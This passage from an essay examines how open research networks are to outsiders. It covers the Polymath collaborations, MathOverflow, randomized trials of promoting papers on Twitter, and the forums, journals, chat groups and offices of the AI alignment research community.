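The design can't show that being outside the network lowers impact. A political scientist who writes an influential article will receive more drafts to comment on, and so more thanks. Matching doesn't account for talent or ambition, which could bring both contacts and citations. Someone who published one article and left academia would probably have few of either. Authors also choose whom to name, and may thank a famous colleague for a brief conversation to impress an editor. Sandra González-Bailón, the senior author, told Times Higher Education that time spent building such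 support "will pay", which is plausible but goes beyond what the data support. A stronger test would assign commenters to drafts at random, as Boudreau and colleagues assigned scientists to rooms.

In The Conversation, Georg and Rose wrote that feedback had a much larger impact on a paper's success when it came from well-connected academics, meaning those whose contacts are themselves well connected, and that these academics were not always the most senior or at the most prestigious universities. A peripheral scientist might therefore gain more from a well-connected colleague than from a famous one, although papers that attract such readers may also have been better to begin with.

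*Citation proximus*, a study of what makes one paper cite another, also supports this. Apart from self-citation, the best predictor was how similar the two papers were in content. Among social factors, how close the authors were to each other mattered many times more than the prestige of the cited author. This could also fit the finding that well-known authors gain most from preprints, because they have more acquaintances. Some citations that look like deference to a famous name may come from people who know the author and had already read the draft.

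## Do open online forums let outsiders contribute to research?

A public forum can let outsiders read and join the discussion behind a piece of research, including its mistakes and half-formed ideas, whereas a preprint shows most of them only the result. Mathematicians have tried this more fully than most scientists, perhaps because they need little equipment and can put much of their work into a written comment.

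### The Polymath Project

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. He invited anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, under this theorem, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, hosted part of the discussion on his own blog. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) describes guidelines that encouraged people to exchange informal ideas quickly instead of going off to work on separate parts of the problem. Less than six weeks after the discussion began, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The participants published under a shared name, D. H. J. Polymath.

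Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that a few people wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone who took part added something influential. Leadership was also important to the project's success. According to Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*, they mapped 1,228 comments and found that a comment's importance did not depend on its author's academic seniority. This is encouraging, but the analysis covers only people who posted. It leaves out any students who stayed silent because they couldn't follow the argument or were afraid of looking foolish in front of two Fields medallists.

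Newcomers also had a lot to read before they could say anything useful. Cranshaw and Kittur suggested ways later sites could help them. In his *update on the polymath project*, Michael Nielsen, who hosted the project's wiki, hoped for entry points that would save people from having to read the whole discussion.

### Who had the ideas?

Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, studied five Polymath projects that led to published papers. In four of them, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the posts. In the first project, that means about 12 people wrote some 125 posts each, while the other 106 averaged three or four. (Cranshaw and Kittur counted only 39 participants, presumably because they included fewer discussions.)

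The most active people replied to one another more often than their number of posts would predict, and so did the occasional contributors. An outsider could therefore post alongside Tao but rarely converse with him. Days with twice as many participants had about 2.75 times as many posts, and the core members wrote more when more occasional contributors were present. Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that the occasional contributors made the core more productive, but a promising idea could also have drawn in both groups at once.

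To find out who introduced new ideas, they compared the mathematical terms in each post with those in other posts. Their measure was

innovation = −(similarity to later posts) × log(similarity to earlier posts)

A post scores highly if it differs from earlier posts and resembles later ones. For example, a post with a similarity of 0.1 to later posts scores 0.46 if its similarity to earlier posts is 0.01, but only 0.30 if that similarity is 0.05. They called the top-scoring quarter of posts innovative and checked which group wrote more of them than expected from its total number of posts.

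| Project | Contributors | Posts | Group that stood out for innovative posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1, 2009 | 118 | 1,867 | Most active |
| Polymath4, 2009–2010 | 63 | 545 | Most active |
| Polymath5, 2009–2012 | 107 | 2,586 | Occasional contributors |
| Polymath8, 2013–2014 | 199 | 3,363 | Most active |
| Polymath15, 2018–2019 | 57 | 1,021 | Second most active |

The measure is crude, since a post with no good idea in it can still introduce a term that everyone then uses. Still, a later event fits the result for Polymath5, which worked on a conjecture of Paul Erdős about sequences of +1s and −1s. The project stalled in 2012. In September 2015 a reader named Uwe Stroinski commented on Tao's blog that Tao's recent work on another question might be connected to the conjecture. Tao proved the conjecture within weeks, using a step from Polymath5, and credited Stroinski with the suggestion.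 Stroinski could make the suggestion without an introduction to Tao, but its effect depended on Tao reading the comment and seeing its value.

### What happened to Polymath

Polymath8 began after Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Mark Lewko said on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site, that this bound was easy to improve. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that other mathematicians found the challenge "irresistible", and they eventually reduced the bound to 246. Pease and colleagues (2020) quote the science writer Philip Ball, who thought separate papers might have taken years to get that far.

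But the two largest advances came from people working alone. Zhang made the first, and James Maynard, then a postdoc, found a more powerful method that the project later used. An outsider with a big idea may not need a forum, or may prefer to keep the idea private until it is finished and she can publish it under her own name.

By 2021 there had been 16 Polymath projects, and six had led to peer-reviewed papers. Several of the others started well but stalled when, according to the participants in Polymath8, the early ideas ran into obstacles and attention fell "below critical mass". A project needs a famous host to attract many participants and enough progress to keep them.

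### Questions and answers on MathOverflow

MathOverflow, which opened in September 2009, requires less commitment. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons*, its questions should be specific and at research level, but too small to be a research programme. *Collaborative Problem Solving* (Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut, 2014) examined 150 of these questions in detail. The median question had about 300 views and four contributors, and only five received no answer.

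One user, A. Rex, asked whether "the theory of categories" is decidable, meaning whether a mechanical procedure could settle every statement in it. A professor objected that the question had no precise meaning yet. Two others, Joel David Hamkins and François Dorais, worked out a precise version and answered the general case. A day later Bjorn Poonen, who knew a different area, built on their answers to solve the special case Rex had asked about. Rex got the kind of help from several specialists that an invisible college provides for its members, without having to know any of them.

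Tausczik and colleagues measured how different kinds of contribution affected the best answer's score, which depends on users' votes. Revising or extending an answer raised the score about as much as providing new information. Criticisms and requests for clarification did not raise it at first, but were followed by higher scores a couple of hours later. Together, these contributions explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in score changes. The site gives reputation points mainly for answers, so a newcomer who spots a gap in a professor's proof may improve the result but receive little credit.

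Most of the people who answer are academics. When Tausczik and colleagues interviewed 16 of the most active users, all were men, and nine were professors, one was a postdoc and six were doctoral students or graduates. In 2011 Tausczik and James Pennebaker had found that users' standing outside the site and their reputation on it each predicted how highly others rated their posts. The two kinds of standing were only moderately correlated, so the site created a partly new ranking, in which a graduate student could rise by answering well. The link with outside standing is harder to interpret, because accomplished mathematicians probably write better answers, but voters may also trust a name they know.

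A reputation on MathOverflow is more valuable if people recognise it outside the site. In *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community* (2012), Tausczik and Pennebaker concluded from users' behaviour that building a reputation was an important reason to contribute. By the time of the study of 150 questions, 66 articles or preprints had acknowledged help from the site. Mathematicians also cite its posts as sources, though in *Citation and Attribution in Open Science* (2016), Tausczik found some problems with how they give credit.

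### Does promotion on Twitter help?

Social media let any scientist advertise a paper. Papers with many tweets tend to have more citations, but this might be because good papers attract both tweets and citations. Several groups have therefore promoted randomly chosen papers to test whether the promotion itself increases citations.

In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) tested whether tweeting about papers increased their citations. The 11 scientists had an average of about 15,000 followers. Each month they took five new papers from a journal, tweeted about one and used the other four as controls. On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls. After three years, the tweeted papers had 7 per cent more citations in one database and 12 per cent more in another,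 but either difference could easily be due to chance.

| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and colleagues, life sciences | 110 promoted, 440 not | One tweet by a scientist | +7% or +12% after three years (could be chance) |
| Public health | 130, half promoted | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | No clear effect after two years |
| European cardiology journals | 694, half promoted | Tweets and a day's free access | +12% (disputed) |
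| Thoracic surgery | 112 | Tweets from 13 accounts | Gain of 3.1 citations against 0.7 after one year (disputed) |
| Headache research | 24 promoted, 24 not | Press releases, graphics and many platforms | +11% to +19% after two years, depending on the database |
| Neurosurgery | 89 promoted, 88 not | One post by the journal | 5.4 citations against 7.1 after two years (could be chance) |
| #TweetTheJournal | 80 promoted, 82 not | Twitter promotion | Median of 1 in both groups after about a year |

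The last two are *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*. In the neurosurgery trial the posts did not even increase downloads.

Some of the disagreement comes from the treatments, since a day of free access or a press campaign could raise citations even if tweets do nothing. More of it comes from the statistics. A few papers get far more citations than the rest, so one popular article can lift a whole group's average. If a model assumes less variation than there is, this luck will look like an effect. When Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, corrected for the problem in the cardiology trial, the 12 per cent gain was no longer significant. He also argued in The Scholarly Kitchen's *fill in the blank leads to more citations* (2022) that the trial was far too small to detect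 the gains it reported. He had earlier questioned the thoracic surgery trial in *Intention to Tweet* (2020). A reanalysis of that trial found no benefit, although the surgeons stand by their result.

Tweeting may still increase a paper's citations slightly. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed to tweet at least 330 papers to confirm a 12 per cent increase, and 770 to confirm 7 per cent. But each of their tweets sent only about 18 people to the paper, and many followers of such accounts are members of the public who will never cite it in a paper. An unknown scientist with 200 followers should expect an even smaller effect.

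Promotion seems to help more when readers have to choose quickly from a long list. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, tweeted about the papers of 519 economists who were looking for jobs, and asked established economists to share a random selection of the tweets. Sharing raised views by 441 per cent. Candidates in the promoted group received about one more invitation to visit an employer and give a talk than the others, who averaged 5.4. Women in that group received 0.9 more job offers. The results for invitations and offers are less certain than the one for views, because a fifth of the candidates did not report their outcomes, and the increase in invitations for tenure-track jobs alone could be due to chance.

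The gains depended on the prestige of both the person sharing the work and the candidate's university. Candidates did better when the sharer had many citations, but not when the sharer had many followers. Candidates from the top 30 universities gained 2.1 invitations. They made up nearly half the sample and the average gain was only about one, so candidates from other universities must have gained little. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an official account could help make candidates' chances more equal. It might do so for women, but in this trial sharing did little for candidates from less prestigious universities.

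### How forums ration attention

Anyone can post a proof in a minute, but an expert may need hours to check it. Open forums therefore need a way to pick out the posts worth reading. MathOverflow uses votes, reputation points and moderators, and LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also rank posts by votes. These methods replace the old mailing list, and they can be fairer or can favor the same people.

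A forum's ranking is more likely to reflect the quality of the contribution itself if readers can check it easily. For example, a student's counterexample is as valid as a professor's. When checking is hard, or people must choose what to read before they've read it, they look for other signs of quality. On r/science, a large Reddit forum, members who displayed an academic degree got more responses than comparable members who didn't, and a doctorate helped most.

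Even experts find it hard to recognise an important idea when it first appears. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues (2016) asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out the Polymath comments that participants had marked as highlights. The students did about as well as the best algorithms, but the task was hard for both. A few people also accounted for more of the activity in the research projects than in similar discussions of Olympiad problems, which have known solutions. Outsiders may therefore find it easiest to take part when a problem is already known to be manageable.

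Some newer projects choose or divide problems so that outsiders can contribute. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a programme that MIT and the education company Art of Problem Solving have run since 2016, with unsolved but approachable problems each year. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports on a collaboration, started by Tao, that worked out which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others, a task made up of about 22 million small questions. Participants wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to trust a stranger's competence. People without graduate training in mathematics contributed. Computer checking removes much of the need for reputation, but only for work that people can state formally and split into pieces. The organisers of both projects still chose the problems, so outsiders could take part but had little say over the agenda.

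AI both worsens and eases the shortage of attention. Stack Overflow, the programming site whose format MathOverflow adopted, banned AI-written answers in December 2022 because they were easy to produce and looked right but were often wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, but there is little direct evidence on how AI-written posts affect research forums. AI can also save experts' time. Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Erdős has led to many online collaborations, and by October 2025 it listed 685 problems as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report using GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

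An outsider can now use AI to search the literature, write up an idea and perhaps prove it. Because everyone else can too, readers have more reason than before to start with authors they know, unless a computer can check the proofs.

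## How open are the public channels of AI alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend. Some prove theorems about how an ideal agent would reason, while others examine trained neural networks or test whether models deceive their users. Much of their discussion takes place on two connected websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone can read both, but getting the field's established researchers to see a post is harder.

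### One discussion on two websites

The team behind LessWrong, a forum about rationality, philosophy and AI, also built the Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum, a site for a related community, the Alignment Forum opened as a trial in July 2018 and officially on 29 October that year. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015.

The AI Alignment Forum's founding FAQ listed two aims: to give established researchers a place to discuss new ideas, and to give people with no professional or social ties to the main organisations a way into the field. The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but that a forum allowed much faster peer review.

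The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share accounts and a database. Every post and comment on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where other users can reply. Forum members can promote a post or comment from LessWrong to the Forum. Each site keeps its own vote score, so readers can see how Forum participants rate a contribution.

The Forum started with 50 to 100 members, and its founding FAQ gave the same figure for the number of people working in the field. Price described groups of about this size in the 1960s. His scientists mailed drafts to one another, whereas the Forum's members agreed to hold at least part of their conversation where any student could read it.

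Membership did not grow with the readership. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, updated in August 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, but the forum still had 50 to 100 members. The administrators usually invite someone only after several existing members are excited to see that person's work, so doing alignment research for a living is not enough to qualify.

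In the early years, one moderator described three usual ways to become a member: writing good comments on LessWrong that members promoted, having a name the moderator recognised from alignment research, or attending an event whose participants the moderators thought should be members. Only the first was open to a stranger who could not attend such an event.

### The rules in 2026

| | Forum member | Established LessWrong user | Newcomer |
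|---|---|---|---|
| Read both sites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post on LessWrong | At once, unless software flags the text as AI-written | At once, unless software flags the text as AI-written | After a moderator approves the first submission |
| Post on the Alignment Forum | At once | After a review of up to three days | After a review of up to three days |
| Promote other people's work to the Forum | Yes | No | No |

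Non-members who try to post on the AI Alignment Forum see a notice that they will get a decision within three days, and at least one sentence of explanation if the answer is no. The post goes on LessWrong either way, so rejection matters less than on arXiv, where a rejected paper doesn't appear at all. But a newcomer presumably has to get past LessWrong's moderators too.

Those moderators read every new user's first post or comment. As LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains, they used to let weak submissions through for users to vote down. In 2023 they began rejecting more of them and listing the rejections on a public page, usually with a reason. They set a high bar for posts about AI, and look for a new and interesting point, new evidence, or an argument that builds on earlier discussion. Few journals let outsiders check their rejections like this. One reader wrote that looking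 through the list hurt their eyes and increased their respect for the moderators.

AI-written text has made LessWrong's moderators stricter. In its standard rejection message, LessWrong tells authors that it gets many AI essays and papers every day and has no time to review them all thoroughly. Under LessWrong's policy, first-time writers may not include any AI-written text. Established users had more freedom until 2026, when LessWrong began automatically rejecting their posts too if detection software gives them a high enough score. Authors must use a labelled block for any text that an AI has written or substantially edited.

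The moderators mainly argue that readers want to know what the author believes, and that an AI rephrasing a sentence can change how confident it sounds without the author noticing. The rule puts people who struggle to write at a disadvantage. One user reported that a comment written with the help of Anthropic's model Claude had received 13 upvotes, while one they wrote alone in the same discussion received 1. Two comments are very weak evidence, but awkward prose does more harm to an outsider whom readers know only through that writing than to a researcher they already know.

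Established authors also find it easier to get the rule explained. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, dictates drafts and has an AI tidy them before he edits them himself. He objected that he would have to label several popular posts as AI output. Moderators replied in the comments that his posts were fine and had scored zero on their detector. They offered to check other people's drafts before publication as well, but a newcomer has to know that the offer exists. (The moderators said that experienced users also misjudge how much an AI has changed their writing, though less often than new ones.)

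### A complaint about membership

In 2021 a doctoral student who worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, publicly complained about being unable to join the Forum. The student had applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. A co-author who was already a member then wrote to a moderator, who suggested that they post their work on LessWrong and have it promoted to the Forum. They posted from the co-author's account instead, and the student applied again but got no reply. When their long review of interpretability papers appeared on the Forum in April 2021, the student was listed as an author but could not answer comments on it.

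The student learned only around this time that people became members mainly by posting on LessWrong, and that nobody was currently responsible for adding them. The complaint was partly about fairness, because a system based on trust can look like a club for friends, and partly about the field's reputation. Having to post on a rationality website and hope for promotion would not reassure academics who already found AI safety eccentric.

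An administrator apologised and said a software bug had caused the trouble with comments. The team had never meant to answer applications, and only consulted them when it next invited people. It also saw members as more like journal editors than authors, because every member can promote other people's work, and by that standard the student did not yet qualify. The administrator added that the team had not followed interpretability closely and might have a blind spot about it.

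This last admission shows how a small group's knowledge can limit who gets in, even if everyone acts in good faith. The moderators could more easily recognise good work in the areas they knew. Interpretability later became the largest category of safety research at the main machine-learning conferences.

The administrator's best argument for selective membership was that almost all the researchers consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum. If so, an open Forum might have attracted few experts, and the rest would have kept talking in private. The evidence that the researchers said this is the administrator's recollection. In a survey of 34 people invited to the trial, only one expected the link with LessWrong to make them contribute less, but the Forum they were joining already had a filter.

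It was also hard to say whether the Forum was more open than academic publishing. LessWrong lets a stranger comment beneath an article and get an answer the same day, which hardly any journal does. Yet the student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Forum. Anyone can submit to a conference and receive a decision, whereas a LessWrong user had to wait for a member to notice a post and promote it, and a few members did nearly all the promoting. One experienced member said the discussion had convinced him that outsiders could contribute more easily than in academia, but that he hadn't known this before.

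Personal contacts did not help much in this case. The administrator thought the student had waited so long partly because the co-author contacted a moderator through Facebook Messenger, and that moderator was busy with other projects. The site's help button would have brought an answer within about a day, but the student didn't know what it was and the co-author had forgotten about it. Unclear rules can therefore keep out even people who know a member, though someone with no contacts might have given up sooner.

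The complaint seems to have had some effect. That August, the Forum introduced the one-sentence explanations for rejections that the student had suggested, along with the three-day review. Outsiders were now entitled to a decision, but the same people still made it. The main thing still missing is the Forum's acceptance rate. Without it, a newcomer can't tell whether a rejection is normal, and nobody can tell whether the reviewers turn away much good work.

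### Safety papers at conferences

Researchers who don't want to depend on the Forum's members can increasingly publish at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. To measure the change, a group used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was labeled as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

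| Year | Safety papers as a share of all accepted papers | Number of safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The group then searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a fixed list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to at least one of them. From 2019 to 2025, roughly a third were. In 2026, it was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the group could get, or about 16 per cent. The field's own organisations are publishing more each year, but most of the growth comes from people outside them.

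That is good evidence that alignment is no longer the work of a hundred people who all know one another. It is weaker evidence that peripheral scientists have gained, because a paper with no link to a listed organisation may come from a famous university. Some authors may also have been doing similar work for years and started calling it safety research when the subject became popular.

The exact shares depend on how the model separated safety from neighbouring subjects such as hallucinations and fairness, and the boundary is unclear. The group published the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can check it. The group also estimates that it missed about 10 per cent of the links to organisations. Neither problem could easily account for a 25-fold rise. A bigger limitation is that the data leave out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

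Conferences are also much more open to some kinds of alignment research than to others. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability and 457 about ways to train models to behave well. Only 27 were about agent foundations, the theory of how ideal agents reason, which the Alignment Forum's predecessor was named after. In the survey of people invited to the trial, respondents most wanted to read posts with new theoretical research, which they rated 4.4 out of 5 on average. A theorist without contacts therefore still depends on the forums far more than someone who runs experiments on language models.

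Funding is more concentrated than authorship. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, while no other philanthropic funder appears in more than about 10. Most safety papers credit none of these funders, so Open Philanthropy does not control the field. But researchers who need a philanthropic grant have had few other funders to apply to.

### A journal for work that fits neither

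The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new publication, want to help the theorists in particular. Their first announcement gave priority to work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine-learning conference, for example because it does not improve a model's score on a standard test.

The Alignment Journal's founders think forums are fast but provide very uneven review of papers. According to the journal's plans, experts rarely examine a post in depth unless it is among the most popular, and they get little professional credit when they do. The founders think conferences put too much weight on short-term improvements in capabilities and rush their reviewers. They also consider traditional journals slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature.

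The founders propose to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. One possible scheme pays $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. One reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The founders tried both ideas at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, and found very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the summaries.

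Paid review could help unknown authors more than famous ones, who can already get experts to read their drafts. An outsider whose paper passes the editors' first check would have two or three specialists read it closely, which isn't guaranteed on a forum. The journal also plans to announce submitted papers and let any researcher volunteer to review one, so a newcomer could become known as a careful reader. But its founders warn that the journal, if badly run, could become another bottleneck where people chase status.

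In 2026 the Alignment Journal announced eight senior editors and seven advisers and began inviting selected papers. Submissions are by invitation only so far, but the journal plans to open them to everyone in October. The editors include professors at MIT and Stanford as well as people with Alignment Forum profiles, so they don't all come from the Forum.

One of the journal's rules could keep out some of the people the journal might help. Authors must first post their paper on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, unless the appropriate server does not accept that type of paper. ArXiv is the natural choice for most technical alignment papers, but first-time authors need an endorsement to post there. An independent researcher may have to find an arXiv author willing to endorse them before the journal will consider the paper.

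### Safety and ethics researchers

The journal is currently unlikely to review papers on the ethics and social effects of AI. The whole subject is divided between safety researchers, who mostly worry about losing control of very capable systems, and ethics researchers, who mostly worry about present harms such as biased decisions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups write papers together.

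They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as safety, those that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and the 609 that matched both as mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and studied the 4,564 who had written at least two.

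By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These figures are consistent if about 47 of every 100 collaborations are within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If people in this network chose partners without regard to field, about 51 of every 100 would be within one group, so the division is real.

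The divide between the two fields may be less deep than 83 per cent suggests. The three percentages add up only if the calculation leaves out mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the total, or assigns each of them to one side. Many researchers with at least two papers had evidently used the vocabulary of both fields, although some terms, such as "transparency", are common enough that a match may not mean much.

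Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile. Their abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the links to 5 per cent of papers, but the analysis ranks authors, not papers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

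Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, modestly below the 21.5 per cent connected when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly closer to safety researchers than to others in ethics.

None of this measures activity on the forums. An ethics researcher could read LessWrong daily and argue in its comments without writing a paper with anyone there. The forums could be bringing the groups together or driving them apart, and conference papers would not show which. Ethics researchers may find it harder to join in. LessWrong's moderators may reject newcomers who ignore the site's earlier discussions or its habits of reasoning, such as putting numbers on uncertainty, and people trained in law or sociology are less likely to have learned those habits. But the two groups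 also disagree about which harms deserve attention, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model would predict that this disagreement would divide them even if both could post wherever they liked.

### Did forum posts bring in people without contacts?

The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that many people without connections had contributed through LessWrong, but they gave no number. If several hundred researchers had written for the Forum by 2021 and it had at most 100 members, most of them were probably not members. However, the Forum refuses membership even to some professional alignment researchers, so many of these non-members may have worked at the same organisations as the members.

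Individual cases show that the forums can introduce people to the field. One commenter on the 2021 FAQ wrote that it was the first clear advice they found when they became interested in alignment late that year. They took it literally and started with the first item on its reading list, a series on agent foundations, but found it a confusing introduction. They later asked the Forum to add courses to the list. A newcomer with a friend in the field would probably have heard about the courses sooner.

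Such cases can't show how often posting leads to a research career, because they leave out the people who tried and failed. Suppose 20 people who started as strangers on LessWrong now work in alignment. If 100 strangers had tried, 1 in 5 would have succeeded, but if 5,000 had tried, only 1 in 250 would have. Some of the 20 might also have entered the field through a university or a training programme if the forums had not existed.

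A researcher could estimate the rate by taking everyone who submitted a first post about alignment in a given year, including those whom moderators rejected, and checking who had a paper, a grant or a job in the field three years later. LessWrong's public archive and its list of rejections would supply most of the names, at least for people who post under their real names. The researcher would also have to ask each person who they knew in the field when they first posted, because the websites don't record that.

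## What do Slack workspaces and Bay Area offices give alignment researchers that forums do not?

Newcomers to alignment research can now learn from public forums some of what they once had to learn in private conversation. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, says that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field from public material, or needed more than 200 hours, because so much depended on talking to a few core researchers. It estimates that by 2020 many people could get started after 20 to 30 hours with the best posts. Lightcone repeated these estimates in an appeal for donations, but even a much smaller improvement would have helped people with no contacts.

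Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley where researchers and writers meet. The campus cost about $3.6 million in 2025, roughly twice the $1.7 million in donations that LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects used. Researchers evidently still want things that a website doesn't give them, such as the early drafts, quick feedback and introductions they get through chat groups and shared offices. Employees of a few companies can also work with AI models that nobody outside has seen.

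### Drafts and chat groups

Price's scientists mailed one another "pre-preprints", and alignment researchers share Google Docs in much the same way. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a question on LessWrong, asked why people were so willing to comment on these drafts and whether they would say as much in public. Some of the commenters' arguments never appear anywhere else, because the author disagrees with them or wants a shorter post. Readers who see only the finished post can't tell which objections the author has already heard and dismissed.

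This can hide important disagreements. Someone outside these discussions later read a small sample of private documents on AI governance. All of them seemed to be based on the assumption that a reasonable amount of spending would make advanced AI safe, so the main problem was to stop competitors from cutting corners. Many technical researchers were saying at the time that no reasonable amount might be enough. This is one reader's impression of a few documents, but it suggests that two groups in a small field could hold incompatible views without noticing.

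Chat groups differ in how people get in. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists a very active, invitation-only Slack workspace for participants and facilitators in courses by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. A newcomer who gets onto a course can presumably obtain an invitation. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, has a Slack for its own network. One organiser planned a group for alignment funders that would admit only people who could show they had directed at least $10,000 to the field. EleutherAI, a research collective that began on the chat service Discord, lets anyone join.

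Belonging to these workspaces and offices can lead to funding. One individual grantmaker described looking for people to fund in Slack and Discord groups, at in-person gatherings and among existing contacts. A researcher who only posted on LessWrong might still have been noticed, but had fewer chances to be.

### Why researchers keep work private

Researchers sometimes keep work private out of ordinary caution. A half-formed idea may be wrong, and trying it on five colleagues risks less embarrassment than trying it on thousands of strangers. According to a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, MIRI had sent many drafts to people at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before publication. The same person thought it was often better to make mistakes in public and let commenters correct them, since otherwise the knowledge stays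 with the few people on a private email thread.

Companies also have commercial secrets, and some researchers fear that their results could help others build dangerous systems. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research*, a question on the EA Forum, asked whether independent researchers could still be effective, given that MIRI had kept its research private by default for more than four years and OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work. One suggestion was for companies to give outsiders access if they signed agreements on confidentiality, competition and publishing. But newcomers would still be unable to build a public reputation if those agreements kept them from publishing.

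A few researchers go further and argue that almost any insight about AI could speed up its development, so trusted people should share their insights only among themselves. This is a good reason to withhold a method for training stronger models, but a much weaker one for withholding objections to a safety plan, which help everyone who might rely on the plan. Secrecy also protects bad work from criticism, and an outsider can't tell whether a hidden result is dangerous or just unconvincing.

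Sharing sensitive work safely depends on trust, and people mostly trust those they know. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes informal networks that pass documents around but are hard to expand safely. Its author knew of policies for containing dangerous information, such as one from the company Conjecture, but of no system that also helped researchers find others working on the same problem. Without one, strangers may unknowingly duplicate each other's secret work.

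### Who can use the offices?

The best-documented office is the one Lightcone ran in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023, which about 500 to 600 people used at some point. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone explained on the office Slack why they had decided to close it, and later copied the messages to LessWrong as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

Pace wrote that the team wanted to invite people whose work it respected and people in good standing with the wider movement, such as those with a large grant or many readers. It kept out people who had broken important norms or whom others would find very unpleasant to be around. Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices in the last year, although he increasingly doubted that it was a sign of great work. Habryka regretted giving in to pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward. Pace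 and Habryka decided who got in, and they had little reason to invent these admissions.

Other offices have opened or grown since. Constellation hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of organisations. FAR.AI, a research organisation previously based at Lightcone's office, opened FAR Labs in March 2023, and it soon had about 30 members. Mox, in San Francisco, gives guest access to the staff of partner organisations.

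| Place | Who can enter | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation, ongoing access | Established people and organisations in its network | By arrangement |
| Constellation, Visiting Fellowship | Full-time AI safety researchers who apply successfully | 3–6 months, with housing, travel and meals but no stipend |
| FAR Labs | People and organisations who apply successfully | Up to four weeks free, then a paid membership |
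| Lighthaven | Mostly people attending events and programmes, plus 10–20 permanent residents | Mostly paid |
| Mox | Members, and staff of partner organisations | Faster consideration for guests who apply to be full members |

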